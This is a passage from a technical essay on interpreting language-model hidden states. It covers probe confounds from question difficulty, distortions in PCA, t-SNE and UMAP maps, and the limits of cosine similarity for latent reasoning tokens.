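If this distance grows during training, the split shows where the growth comes from. An increase in U alone would mean that a given question shifts all eight blocks in the same way. The blocks would then be "block-specific and sample-dependent", in Aichberger and Hochreiter's phrase, but every block after the first would be redundant. An increase in R would mean that the differences between questions vary from block to block. The perpendicular pair shows that R is not zero. Comparing R/(S + U + R) before and after training would show whether R is typically a large share of the total and whether training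 made it so.

Position alone makes blocks differ, so some of these effects arise without any reasoning. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) separates each hidden state into a positional vector and a semantic vector, and the positional vector into a mean and an offset for each position. Song and Zhong found that the average effects of successive positions lie on a smooth, often spiral curve that occupies only about ten of the model's dimensions. The curve still appeared when they gave random tokens to BLOOM, another language model. Eight consecutive blocks might therefore occupy eight different places on a plot regardless of their content.

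Position can also produce an interaction. In a longer question, the last block is farther from the opening words, and the attention pattern may change between the first and last blocks in a way that depends on length. To control for this, one can compare only questions with the same number of tokens, or fit a linear regression of each state on question length and analyse the residuals.

Paraphrases help interpret the distances between hidden states. Suppose someone writes five versions of each test question, with the same numbers and answer but different wording. If the states for two versions of one question are as far apart as those for two unrelated questions, the states mostly reflect wording. A stricter test is to change one number and leave the rest of the question unchanged. A state that holds the result of a calculation should move more when the number changes than when the wording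 does, even though less of the text has changed.

A permutation test then shows whether grouping by question could be a coincidence. For one block, take the ratio of the variance between questions to the variance between versions of the same question. Shuffle the assignment of the 6,595 texts to questions, recompute the ratio, and repeat this many times. If b of B shuffles give a ratio at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

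p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. The shuffles have to move whole texts rather than individual distances, because each question takes part in 1,318 distances and they are therefore not independent. Shuffling only among texts of similar length prevents length from producing a significant result.

The untrained model would almost certainly pass this test too, because versions of one question share numbers and often names. Testing Aichberger and Hochreiter's claim therefore requires comparing the two models' ratios, with an uncertainty range obtained by resampling questions together with all their versions. If training clearly raises the ratio, it has made the blocks more sensitive to what a question asks than to how it is phrased.

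### Predicting a correct answer from a block

Aichberger and Hochreiter also trained a linear probe for each block to predict whether the answer the model gives after that block is correct. Each probe learned from 256 questions and was tested on others. With 2,048 numbers per state, a probe can usually fit 256 labels perfectly even if they are random, so only its performance on the other questions is evidence that the states carry information about correctness.

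The score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Averaged over 16 splits of the data, the results were as follows:

| Block | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.848 | 0.850 | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.845 |

A probe can thus predict from the blocks whether the answer will be correct. But it could do this by recognising difficult questions, without any information about how the calculation in the block went.

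Question difficulty can produce scores of this size. Lugoloobi and Foster's team trained linear probes to predict success from hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, the probes had an AUROC of 0.84, averaged over three maths datasets that included GSM8K. Probes on word frequencies and on question length reached only 0.64 and 0.61. A state at the end of the question is therefore a much stronger baseline than surface features of the text, and can predict success about as well as Aichberger and Hochreiter's memory blocks, although the models and datasets differ.

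The question alone can predict whether a model will answer correctly better than the model's own hidden states can. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predicted which trivia questions Llama 3.1 8B would answer correctly. A classifier that used question vectors from a separate OpenAI model scored 0.852, while a direction in Llama's hidden states scored 0.804. The direction generalised better to most other kinds of question, so the two methods used at least partly different signals. On GSM8K, however, directions learned from trivia scored only 0.50 to 0.60 across six models. Aichberger and Hochreiter both trained and tested their probes on GSM8K, where cues specific to that dataset can help.

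Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, explains why the usual evaluation cannot separate difficulty from information about a particular attempt. An AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If λ is the share of these pairs in which both answers belong to the same problem, then

AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

A probe that detects only difficulty gives every attempt at a given problem the same score, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. If there is only one attempt per problem, λ is 0, and the overall AUROC depends entirely on comparisons between different problems. This applies to Aichberger and Hochreiter's probes, which each evaluate one answer per question.

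In his own experiment, Bulut trained a probe on hidden states from the first four tokens of reasoning, using 128 maths problems with 256 attempts each. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 across problems, but 0.496 when he compared attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. A later check found some information about individual attempts, but it was concentrated in three of those 22 problems.

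Question difficulty does not always fully explain a probe's accuracy. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a model that runs its layers several times for each token. On a logic task, a probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning for two answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect. It scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs. On GSM8K, where the model was right about 95% of the time, the same comparison was inconclusive.

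A first control for the memory blocks is to train the same probe on the last token of the question and measure how much the blocks add. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly counts a probe as evidence of model-internal information only to the extent that it beats a classifier trained on features of the prompt.

Reasoning in Memory also allows a comparison within questions, since the model gives an answer after every block. For Llama-3.2-1B, at least one block led to a correct answer on 51.4% of questions, while the last block did so on 42.1%. On at least 9.3% of questions, or roughly 120, an earlier block led to a correct answer but the last one did not. If the probes score the correct blocks higher on these questions, question difficulty cannot be the reason.

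### Choosing between the blocks' answers

Aichberger and Hochreiter come close to such a comparison when they use the probes to choose an answer. They group blocks that give the same answer, combine the probes' estimated probabilities within each group, and pick the group with the highest total confidence. When at least one block is right, this chooses a correct answer 90% of the time.

The 90% figure is less impressive when compared with always taking the last block. If the figure comes from the same Llama-3.2-1B answers, taking the last block would already be right in 82% of these cases (42.1/51.4). The probes would then raise overall accuracy from 42.1% to about 46.3%, closing a little under half of the gap to 51.4%. Many of the 90% must also be questions on which most or all blocks agree, so the choice of block makes little difference.

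Successful selection does not rule out the possibility that the probe learned only difficulty, either. Such a probe would give all eight blocks roughly the same probability, so the procedure would in effect take a majority vote, which may work well without using the hidden states. Kirin ran into this problem with finished answers to the same question. Once a baseline included how far those answers agreed, the early probe added nothing measurable to decisions about when the model should abstain. The 90% therefore has to beat a majority vote among the eight blocks.

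The flat profile across blocks fits the difficulty explanation, because a question is equally hard at every block. It provides no evidence that information about correctness builds up from block to block. But the blocks could still be computing something. Each probe predicts the answer given after its own block, and the second training stage requires a final answer after every block, so each block could contain its own, equally accurate estimate of whether its answer is right.

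Training a probe on one block to predict whether another block's answer is correct would help to separate these possibilities. On questions where the first and last blocks disagree, a probe that detects only question difficulty should predict an answer's correctness no better from the block that produced it than from the other block. If the block that produced the answer gives clearly better predictions, its state carries information about its own answer.

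### The gain in accuracy

Aichberger and Hochreiter's other evidence comes from the model's performance. They compared Reasoning in Memory with the same models trained to answer directly, and with models trained to write out their reasoning. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, using the answer after the last block for Reasoning in Memory:

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning in Memory | Written reasoning |
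|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.2% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

On GSM-Hard, a harder set that the models did not train on, Llama-3.2-1B improved from 5.3% to 10.5%. The memory blocks added almost no delay. The first token of the answer appeared after 16 milliseconds, compared with 420 milliseconds for written reasoning.

These gains are large, and measuring them requires no projection or probe. The whole procedure works better than direct-answer training, but the two differ in more than the contents of the blocks. The first stage trains the model on hundreds of thousands of written solutions that direct-answer training does not use, and GPT-2 had an additional round of training on written reasoning before that. Runs that skipped the first stage and trained only on final answers levelled off well below the full method,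 so the reasoning steps clearly helped. They may have helped partly by improving how the model processes the question, which it can still attend to directly when it answers.

The markers around each block are another possible source of improvement. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) studied models that use latent tokens to reason about images, and tested the slots, their boundary markers and the output format separately. Much of the benefit was associated with the markers and format, and with more focused attention to the image while the model generated its latent tokens. The results did not support the idea that the slots store recoverable visual content. Those models are of a different kind, but Reasoning in Memory also surrounds its slots with markers and trains the model to answer in a fixed format.

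After the second stage, accuracy stayed at about 43% across a wide range of block numbers and sizes, so the model does not seem to need eight blocks to perform well. But the later blocks do have some effect, because the model's answers to some questions changed from one block to the next, more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong. This effect could come from information stored in the blocks or from the extra positions and markers. To find out which, someone would need to replace the contents of a block and leave everything else in place.

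## Maps of GPT-2 and Llama made with PCA, UMAP and t-SNE

Aichberger and Hochreiter used PCA plots to support a claim about particular slots. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) instead plotted the internal vectors of GPT-2 and Llama to see what patterns would appear. Besides PCA, they used UMAP, a non-linear method that, like the older t-SNE, is designed to keep neighbouring points close together on a two-dimensional map. UMAP and t-SNE often show clearer groups than PCA does, but they can greatly exaggerate the distances between groups.

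Ning and colleagues recorded vectors at six points in every layer: after each of the two normalisation steps, after attention, after the MLP, and after the model adds each of those two outputs to the hidden state. The texts came from books written before 1919, with 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 of 2,048 tokens for Llama-7B. Before drawing any maps, they used PCA to reduce Llama's vectors from 4,096 numbers to 512.

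### Long vectors and the effect of rescaling

In the middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama, hidden states at the first position have much larger norms than those at other positions. In Llama, most tokens in the vocabulary produce a hidden state with a very large norm when they come first, not just the start marker. The increase in norm appears after a few layers and shrinks near the last layers.

A single long vector can largely determine the first axis of a PCA plot. Suppose 999 hidden states have a total variance of 1, spread over many directions, and one more state lies 100 units from their mean. That state adds about 10 to the variance along its own direction. The first principal component then accounts for about 91% of the variance and mostly separates that state from the other 999.

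For this reason Ning and colleagues often left out the first position or rescaled every vector to length 1. Hidden states grow longer with depth, so the later layers dominated the plots made without rescaling. After rescaling, the plots showed a steady progression from layer to layer. Rescaling barely changed the plots of position effects in GPT-2 and made them slightly clearer in Llama.

Rescaling has a cost, since it makes h and 3h identical and hides anything a model encodes in a vector's length. It also leaves a shared mean in place. Ning and colleagues ran PCA without subtracting the mean, in order to keep the origin in its place. PCA then works with the matrix

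(1/n) Σ hᵢhᵢᵀ = C + μμᵀ

where C is the usual covariance matrix and μ the mean. If the mean is long, the first axis may point mostly along μ and show little of how the states differ.

### What the maps showed

The main finding is that the outputs of attention and the MLP, taken before the model adds them to the hidden state, occupied separate regions of the PCA plots in the middle layers of both models, with or without rescaling. As far as Ning and colleagues know, nobody had documented this separation before.

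Each point in those plots is an average over all passages for one position at one layer. If position replaces slot in the earlier decomposition, averaging over inputs removes the input effect and the interaction, leaving only the mean and the position effect. The plots therefore cannot show whether hidden states carry input-specific information. PCA never increases distances, so averages that are separated in the plots are also separated in the original space, but individual vectors could still overlap.

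The UMAP maps show individual vectors. Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to 100,000 of them and placed another 500,000 on the map. Attention and MLP outputs again fell into distinct regions. A linear classifier, trained on vectors from some passages and tested on vectors from others, would measure how separable the two kinds of output are without relying on a map. Even a perfect score would show only that the classifier can identify which component produced a vector, not that the vector carries information about the text.

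To study position, Ning and colleagues averaged the hidden states over passages and layers and plotted every pair of the first six principal components. GPT-2's positions followed wavy curves, which fits earlier findings that its learned position vectors form a kind of helix. Llama's first few positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud. They don't settle the cause, which may be the way Llama encodes position, or attention outputs becoming more alike as they draw on more preceding tokens.

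### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

t-SNE starts from hidden states x₁, …, xₙ and looks for points y₁, …, yₙ on a plane whose neighbour relations are similar. In the formulation of Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, it works as follows:

1. For each state i, t-SNE gives every other state j a probability of being its neighbour, using a Gaussian curve of width σᵢ:

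   p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²), summing over k ≠ i

2. It adjusts σᵢ until these probabilities have a chosen perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits, and it acts as an effective number of neighbours. The user sets one value for all states.

3. It averages the two directions, so that pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

4. On the map, it computes similarities with a curve that has a heavier tail than the Gaussian:

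   qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹, summing over all pairs k ≠ l

5. It moves the points by gradient descent to reduce the loss Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

For example, if a state has only two others around it, at distances 1 and 3, and 2σ² is 4, the Gaussian values are exp(−1/4) ≈ 0.78 and exp(−9/4) ≈ 0.11. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, with a perplexity of 1.4.

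The loss is high when two states are neighbours in the original space (large p) but far apart on the map (small q). It is lower when distant states are placed close together. Two dimensions cannot fit all the moderately distant neighbours that a high-dimensional space can, so the heavy tail in step 4 makes room by stretching distances on the map. With 2σ² = 4, a distance of 6 has a Gaussian value of exp(−9), or 0.00012. Before normalisation, the curve used on the map falls to that value only at a distance of 90.

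UMAP builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours and then draws the graph in two dimensions. Users choose the number of neighbours and a minimum distance between points on the map. A 2025 review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, compares UMAP and t-SNE to physical systems in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. The main difference is that attraction is stronger in UMAP, which makes clusters tighter and more pronounced.

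UMAP and t-SNE can give noticeably different pictures of the same data. De Bodt's team used vectors from a language model to map 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. UMAP separated broad topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasised subtopics such as individual countries. The PCA plot was blurred and kept only 6.6% of the variance, so the two non-linear maps were far more useful for exploring the collection.

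### Why the size, spacing and gaps are unreliable

You can't infer much about a cluster's spread in the original space from its size on a t-SNE map, because t-SNE sets σᵢ separately for each point. Suppose one cluster is an exact copy of another, enlarged ten times, and the two are far apart. To reach the same perplexity, t-SNE makes σᵢ ten times larger in the enlarged cluster. The neighbour probabilities within the two clusters are then the same, so nothing in the loss favours drawing one larger than the other.

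Distances between clusters are also unreliable. The loss depends mostly on pairs of points with substantial neighbour probabilities, and the probabilities between points in two distant clusters are almost zero. De Bodt and colleagues recommend removing the tick marks from the axes of t-SNE and UMAP plots because the marks make the distances look measurable.

Bergam and colleagues show that t-SNE can exaggerate the visible gaps without limit, and these gaps are the feature readers are most tempted to interpret. Adding the same constant c to every squared distance between two different states multiplies every Gaussian value for state i by exp(−c/2σᵢ²), and this factor cancels in step 1. The probabilities do not change, so t-SNE has the same possible maps as before.

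To measure how distinct clusters are in the original space, they use the silhouette score. For one point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of a dataset is the average over its points. If all distances are 1 within clusters and 3 between them, the score is 2/3, or 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance turns 1 into √101, or 10.05, and 3 into √109, or 10.44. The score falls to 0.04, but the t-SNE maps remain the same.

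Bergam and colleagues prove this in general. For any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points, and any ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is ε times as large and whose t-SNE maps are identical at every perplexity. They also built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The impostor's clusters were far weaker than those in the real data, but they looked essentially the same on the map.

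Adding c to every squared distance is equivalent to moving each state by √(c/2) along a new direction of its own. Hidden states with many details particular to their own texts could plausibly be in a roughly similar position. A small difference shared by a whole group could then appear on a t-SNE map as a wide gap. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this can be useful when the details are noise. The gap reflects a real ordering of distances, since states in the same group are still each other's nearest neighbours, but its width does not show how strong the grouping is.

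Their second theorem, which is more worrying, shows that any two maps t-SNE can produce could come from two datasets whose squared distances are arbitrarily close. In a demonstration with 200 points, all almost equally far apart, changing the squared distances by about 1% produced completely different pictures, some with clear clusters. PCA plots of such data can also change considerably, because almost equal distances leave PCA without clearly preferred directions. But PCA cannot stretch distances, and readers could see from an explained variance of only a few percent that the plot leaves out nearly all the variance. Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP was similarly unstable on these datasets, although adding a constant does not leave its maps exactly the same.

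A map can also show a gap between groups when some points actually lie between them. De Bodt and colleagues note that in genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one population's cluster rather than between the two. For cells from developing brain tissue, t-SNE and UMAP emphasised separate clusters and did not show the continuous development. The same could happen with hidden states that change gradually, for example with the size of a number in the question.

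t-SNE also represents outliers poorly. According to a third theorem by Bergam and colleagues, no finished t-SNE map of a large dataset can separate one point from the rest by much more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice, the separation rarely exceeded 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the others, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones apart. A very long hidden state at the first position could therefore dominate a PCA plot but look ordinary on a t-SNE map of the same vectors.

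A few unusual points can also change where a map places all the others. Bergam and colleagues added 220 artificial points to a set of language-model vectors for 2,225 BBC articles, choosing the points to be near neighbours of many articles. This halved the silhouette score of the five topics on the t-SNE map, although the article vectors had not changed.

Because UMAP involves randomness, Ning and colleagues repeated their maps, and attention and MLP outputs separated every time. However, an appendix to the ICLR Blogposts version, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, reports that some Llama maps contained a few distant outliers that squeezed all the other points into a small area. One outlier was an MLP output at a full stop after the words "Russian Pancakes". Most of the others that the team traced were attention outputs at vertical bars in a different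 passage. UMAP placed the two kinds of outlier almost on top of each other, but the cosine similarity between one of each kind was only about 0.08, so they were nearly unrelated by the measure UMAP used.

There are still reasons to use such maps. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues cite, show that t-SNE displays clusters when the data contain sufficiently well-separated ones. De Bodt and colleagues value the maps for suggesting hypotheses and exposing errors in data. Chari and Pachter, whose 2023 work on single-cell genetics both teams discuss, consider t-SNE and UMAP unreliable even for exploration. De Bodt and colleagues agree that a two-dimensional map should not be used to support definitive statements, and advise against running clustering or classification on its coordinates. For hidden states, that means using a map to choose a hypothesis and testing it on the original vectors.

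### Smooth curves from random walks

PCA has an artefact of its own, which affects paths. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a point that takes a random step at each moment:

x(t) = x(t−1) + random step

When a random walk takes place in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another and the path has no preferred direction. Its PCA plot is still a smooth curve, because each position includes all the earlier steps, which makes positions close in time similar. The beginning and end of the walk differ most, and PCA puts that difference on the first axis.

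For a walk of n steps, the k-th eigenvalue is

λₖ = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)])

which is close to n²/(π²k²) when n is large. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the k-th component's share of the variance is

6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore accounts for 60.8% of the variance and the second for 15.2%, so a two-dimensional plot keeps 76% of the variance even though the path has no two-dimensional structure.

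The position along component k follows cos(πkt/n), so the first component traces half a wave, the second a full wave and the third one and a half. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1. Other pairs of components give looping Lissajous curves. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein followed the roughly 25 million parameters of ResNet-50, an image classifier, through training. In the middle of training, the PCA plots strongly resembled those of a random walk, but the first component had a larger share of the variance. This suggests that the network also moved steadily in one direction. The smooth curve in the plots is not evidence of this, because a random walk would also produce one.

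Smooth signals of other kinds have the same effect. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's work on "phantom oscillations" in neuroscience. When signals vary smoothly in time or space, or are shifted copies of one another, PCA returns oscillating components even if nothing in the data oscillates. Very different datasets can produce similar oscillating components, so the components are hard to interpret.

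A smooth path across training checkpoints, like that of Aichberger and Hochreiter's memory blocks, is thus weak evidence that training organised the hidden states. Distances in the original space are more informative, because the average squared distance between two checkpoints grows in proportion to the number of steps between them in a random walk, but with the square of that number when movement is steady in one direction. Retraining the model from different random starting weights would also test whether the same relations between slots emerge.

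The waves in GPT-2's position plots need a similar check, since any smooth sequence of position vectors could produce them. On a real helix, the squared distance between positions m apart includes the term 2r²(1 − cos ωm), where r is the radius and ω is the angle turned per position. This term rises and falls as m increases, whereas the squared distance in a random walk grows steadily. Distances between the original vectors would show this pattern without any projection.

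### A compact cluster in A*-Thought-V2

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) read too much into a plot in A\*-Thought-V2. Their method trains a model to write some reasoning steps as text and replace others with latent tokens. One figure shows PCA projections of the hidden states for a single problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In two dimensions the latent tokens form a compact cluster apart from the text tokens, and in three they occupy an intermediate region along the path of reasoning. They take this to suggest that latent tokens "encode structured compressed reasoning information".

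The separation is probably real, because PCA does not create gaps. But latent tokens would differ from text tokens whatever they contained. The model's input at a text position is the vector of a vocabulary item, while its input at a latent position is the final hidden state from the previous position. The training target for text is one correct token, while the target for a latent token is an average over all the tokens in the step it replaces. Most steps share common words and symbols, so these averages resemble one another, which encourages the model to produce similar hidden states for latent tokens.

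The compactness is less certain than the separation. In two example outputs from Xu and colleagues, the models used only eight and nine latent tokens, whereas answers to AIME problems average about 20,000 tokens. If the plotted problem is similar, the text tokens almost entirely determine the axes, and the plot could hide large differences between the latent tokens.

One control is to put meaningless vectors in the latent positions, such as averages of tokens from an unrelated problem. If the resulting hidden states fell into the same cluster, the cluster would reflect the format. The claim about reasoning would need evidence that a latent token's state encodes which step it replaced, for example from a probe that can predict the step on new problems.

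Xu and colleagues also use PCA to decide which steps to compress. For each problem, they project the question, the reasoning steps and the solution into three dimensions. They measure the angle between each step's movement and the overall direction from question to solution, and compress the steps with large angles. The table compares their distribution of angles with the distribution for random directions in three dimensions, where the share of angles below θ is (1 − cos θ)/2.

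| Angle | Steps in A*-Thought-V2 | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| 30–60° | 18.5% | 18.3% |
| 60–90° | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| 90–120° | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| 120–150° | 17.8% | 18.3% |
| 150–180° | 7.0% | 6.7% |

The two distributions are nearly identical, so the projected steps show almost no overall tendency to move towards the solution. Individual angles may still be informative. Steps with small angles more often contained words such as "hence" and "simplify", while steps with large angles more often contained words such as "wait" and "maybe". On three years of AIME problems, choosing steps by their angles gave higher average accuracy than using random angles, with answers 7.5% shorter. These comparisons support the selection rule much better than the shape of the path does.

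### Measuring how faithful a map is

The simplest measure is neighbour preservation. It is the share of a state's k nearest neighbours in the original space that are also among its k nearest on the map, averaged over all states. With 1,000 states and k = 10, a random map would score about 1%.

Trustworthiness looks at the false neighbours, meaning states that are among the k nearest on the map but not in the original space, and penalises each by how distant it really is. If state j is the r(i,j)-th nearest neighbour of state i in the original space, then

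T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σ (r(i,j) − k)

where the sum runs over all false neighbours and k is less than half of n. A perfect score is 1. A random map scores about 0.5, so a value of 0.6 is poor even though it may look respectable. The companion measure, continuity, swaps the two spaces and penalises true neighbours that the map has moved away.

Neighbour preservation and trustworthiness can differ sharply. Suppose that, for each of 1,000 states, the ten nearest points on the map are its 11th to 20th nearest neighbours in the original space. Neighbour preservation is then 0, but trustworthiness is 0.994, because every false neighbour ranks just outside the true ten nearest. Reporting both scores shows whether a map has many errors, large errors, or both.

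Neither measure covers the overall layout, which de Bodt and colleagues assess by correlating the distances between all pairs of points in the original space with those on the map. Across their four datasets, t-SNE best preserved the ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to preserve all distances, had the highest correlations. According to the review, absolute scores are hard to judge because the best possible score for a two-dimensional map of the data is usually unknown.

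A map with a high neighbour score can also exaggerate clusters. Neighbour preservation, trustworthiness and continuity depend only on the order of the distances, and adding a constant to every squared distance leaves that order unchanged. The invented datasets with silhouette scores of 0.67 and 0.04 would therefore get the same scores on all three measures for the same map. To find out whether hidden states form groups by slot or by question, one has to compute the silhouette score from the original vectors and compare it with the score on the map.

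## Latent visual tokens with nearly identical directions

Measuring similarity in the original space avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional map, but it can still mislead. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that generate latent tokens while answering questions about images. The latent tokens for different images and questions pointed in almost the same direction. Li and colleagues concluded that the tokens encode little information about the input, but this does not follow from high cosine similarity. Their finding that the models hardly need these tokens is better supported, because they replaced the tokens and measured the effect on accuracy.

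### How Monet, LVR and Mirage generate latent tokens

The study covers three vision-language models, which convert an image into a sequence of vectors and process these together with the question. Each model outputs a special start marker, generates a fixed number of latent tokens from its last-layer hidden states, and then resumes generating text.

The models differ in how their developers trained the latent tokens:

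- For LVR, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Visual Reasoning*, used images with a box around the region that matters for the question. They trained the latent tokens to reproduce the vectors of that region, with the mean squared error as the loss.
- For Mirage, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Mental Imagery*, made a helper image for each problem, such as a map with the correct route drawn in red. They averaged its features into a few vectors and trained the latent tokens to point in the same directions. A second stage drops this target and trains only the text.
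- For Monet, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, first let the latent tokens attend to a helper image that the following text could not attend to. They trained the latent tokens so that the text's hidden states resembled those computed with the helper image in view. A later stage trains the model to reproduce these latent tokens without the helper image.

### Comparing 100 inputs

Li and colleagues tested Monet and LVR on 100 questions sampled from five benchmarks, and Mirage on its own route-planning puzzles. The benchmarks include photographs, documents and tables. They compared latent tokens at the same position across different inputs, and compared all the latent tokens within one input with each other.

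Cosine similarities were high in both comparisons and rose as the models generated more latent tokens. Within one input, LVR's tokens became nearly uniform by the second step and Monet's by the fifth. Mirage's tokens varied little at any point. Text tokens and image tokens had much lower similarities.

Li and colleagues plot these cosines but don't tabulate them. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for LVR, Monet and two related models, using 300 questions from the VisCoT dataset. The table shows the average cosine between vectors for different inputs, both for the latent tokens the models generated and for the target vectors used in training.

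| Model | Generated tokens | Training targets |
|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| LVR | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Monet | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| LanteRn | 0.97–0.98 | 0.60 |

LVR generates tokens that are far more alike than its training targets, so it does not reproduce the targets' variety. Monet's targets, however, are even more alike than the tokens it generates.

Viveiros and colleagues also ranked all 300 targets by their cosine similarity to each generated token. For LVR, the correct target came first in about 10 of the 300 cases (3.3%), compared with one expected by chance. The directions therefore contain some information about the particular input, but far too little to identify it reliably.

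### What a high cosine leaves open

A large shared mean can push every cosine towards 1, as in the earlier calculation. Solving its formula for r, the length of the states' unrelated deviations from the mean μ, gives

r / |μ| = √(1/cos − 1)

Monet's average cosine of 0.91 thus allows deviations 31% as long as the mean vector. Even a cosine of 0.98 allows deviations of 14%.

A few coordinates with very large values can also make cosine similarity high. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls them rogue dimensions and reports that their values often depend on a token's position or on whether it is a full stop. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens in the first position had an average cosine above 0.99, even when they were different words. At other positions the averages were 0.62 and 0.56. Latent tokens at the same position in the sequence also follow the same start marker, so some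 of their similarity may come from this shared format.

Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, found one such trace of the format in ReaLVR, their extension of LVR. They converted 376 latent tokens from 47 questions into word predictions, and every prediction was an opening angle bracket, the first character of the marker that ends the latent tokens. The tokens had a cosine of 0.41 with the direction for that character. This shared direction alone would give two otherwise unrelated tokens a cosine of about 0.41², or 0.17, so it can explain only part of a similarity near 1.

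Latent tokens can carry information about the task even when their cosines are high. In the same work, Xiao and colleagues averaged the latent tokens for each of 697 questions from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception tasks. The averages had a cosine of 0.996 for questions from the same task and 0.991 for questions from different tasks, yet a linear probe identified the task with 99.9% accuracy on held-out questions. Their results table attributes these tokens to LVR, although the main text cites the probe in a discussion of ReaLVR. Li and colleagues had inferred from high cosines that latent tokens do not capture even coarse differences between tasks. If the table is right, this inference fails for LVR, one of the three models they studied.

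However, the probe identified the task equally well from the hidden state just before the latent tokens. The tokens may only repeat information that is obvious from the question's wording, so the probe does not show that they computed anything.

In another case, similar vectors carried information that the model needed. Viveiros and colleagues built puzzles that involve applying one shape's rotation to a new shape and choosing the result from four options. They trained LanteRn on these puzzles and gave it latent tokens computed from a picture of the rotation. It answered 86% correctly, compared with 30% when the tokens came from a random picture. The informative tokens had an average cosine of 0.90 with one another. When the model had to generate its own tokens, the average cosine was 0.98 and accuracy fell to 33%. An average cosine near 1 therefore doesn't show whether the tokens are useful.

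Cosine similarity with a training target is also an unreliable measure of quality. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, trained five versions of LVR and found a correlation of −0.94 between this cosine and accuracy on V\*, a benchmark for finding small details in images. Most of that correlation comes from two versions, which had the highest cosines (about 0.77) and the lowest accuracy (57.1%). Among the other three, accuracy was slightly higher where the cosine was higher. The experiment shows that a closer match to the target doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, but it doesn't establish that it generally reduces accuracy.

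### Centring, standardising and whitening

Three corrections reduce the influence of shared or dominant components. Let μ be the mean of the states, σⱼ the standard deviation of coordinate j, and C the covariance matrix. Then

- centring subtracts the mean: x = h − μ;
- standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation: xⱼ / σⱼ;
- whitening gives every direction the same variance, including directions that combine several coordinates: z = C^(−1/2) x.

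Take four invented states, where the correct answer is "yes" for the first and third and "no" for the second and fourth:

(300, 40, 2), (300, 20, 4), (300, −20, −4), (300, −40, −2)

All their cosines are above 0.96. The cosine between the first two changes as follows:

| Treatment | First state | Second state | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (300, 40, 2) | (300, 20, 4) | 0.998 |
| Centring | (0, 40, 2) | (0, 20, 4) | 0.989 |
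| Standardising | (1.26, 0.63) | (0.63, 1.26) | 0.80 |
| Whitening | (1.31, −0.54) | (0.54, 1.31) | 0 |

Centring removes the constant 300, but the second coordinate still dominates. Standardising puts the second and third coordinates on the same scale, and whitening also removes the correlation between them. The table omits the first coordinate because it is always zero after centring. On the original states, a linear probe with weights (0, 0.1, −1) returns 2 for "yes" and −2 for "no", so the answer was perfectly decodable even though the cosine was 0.998.

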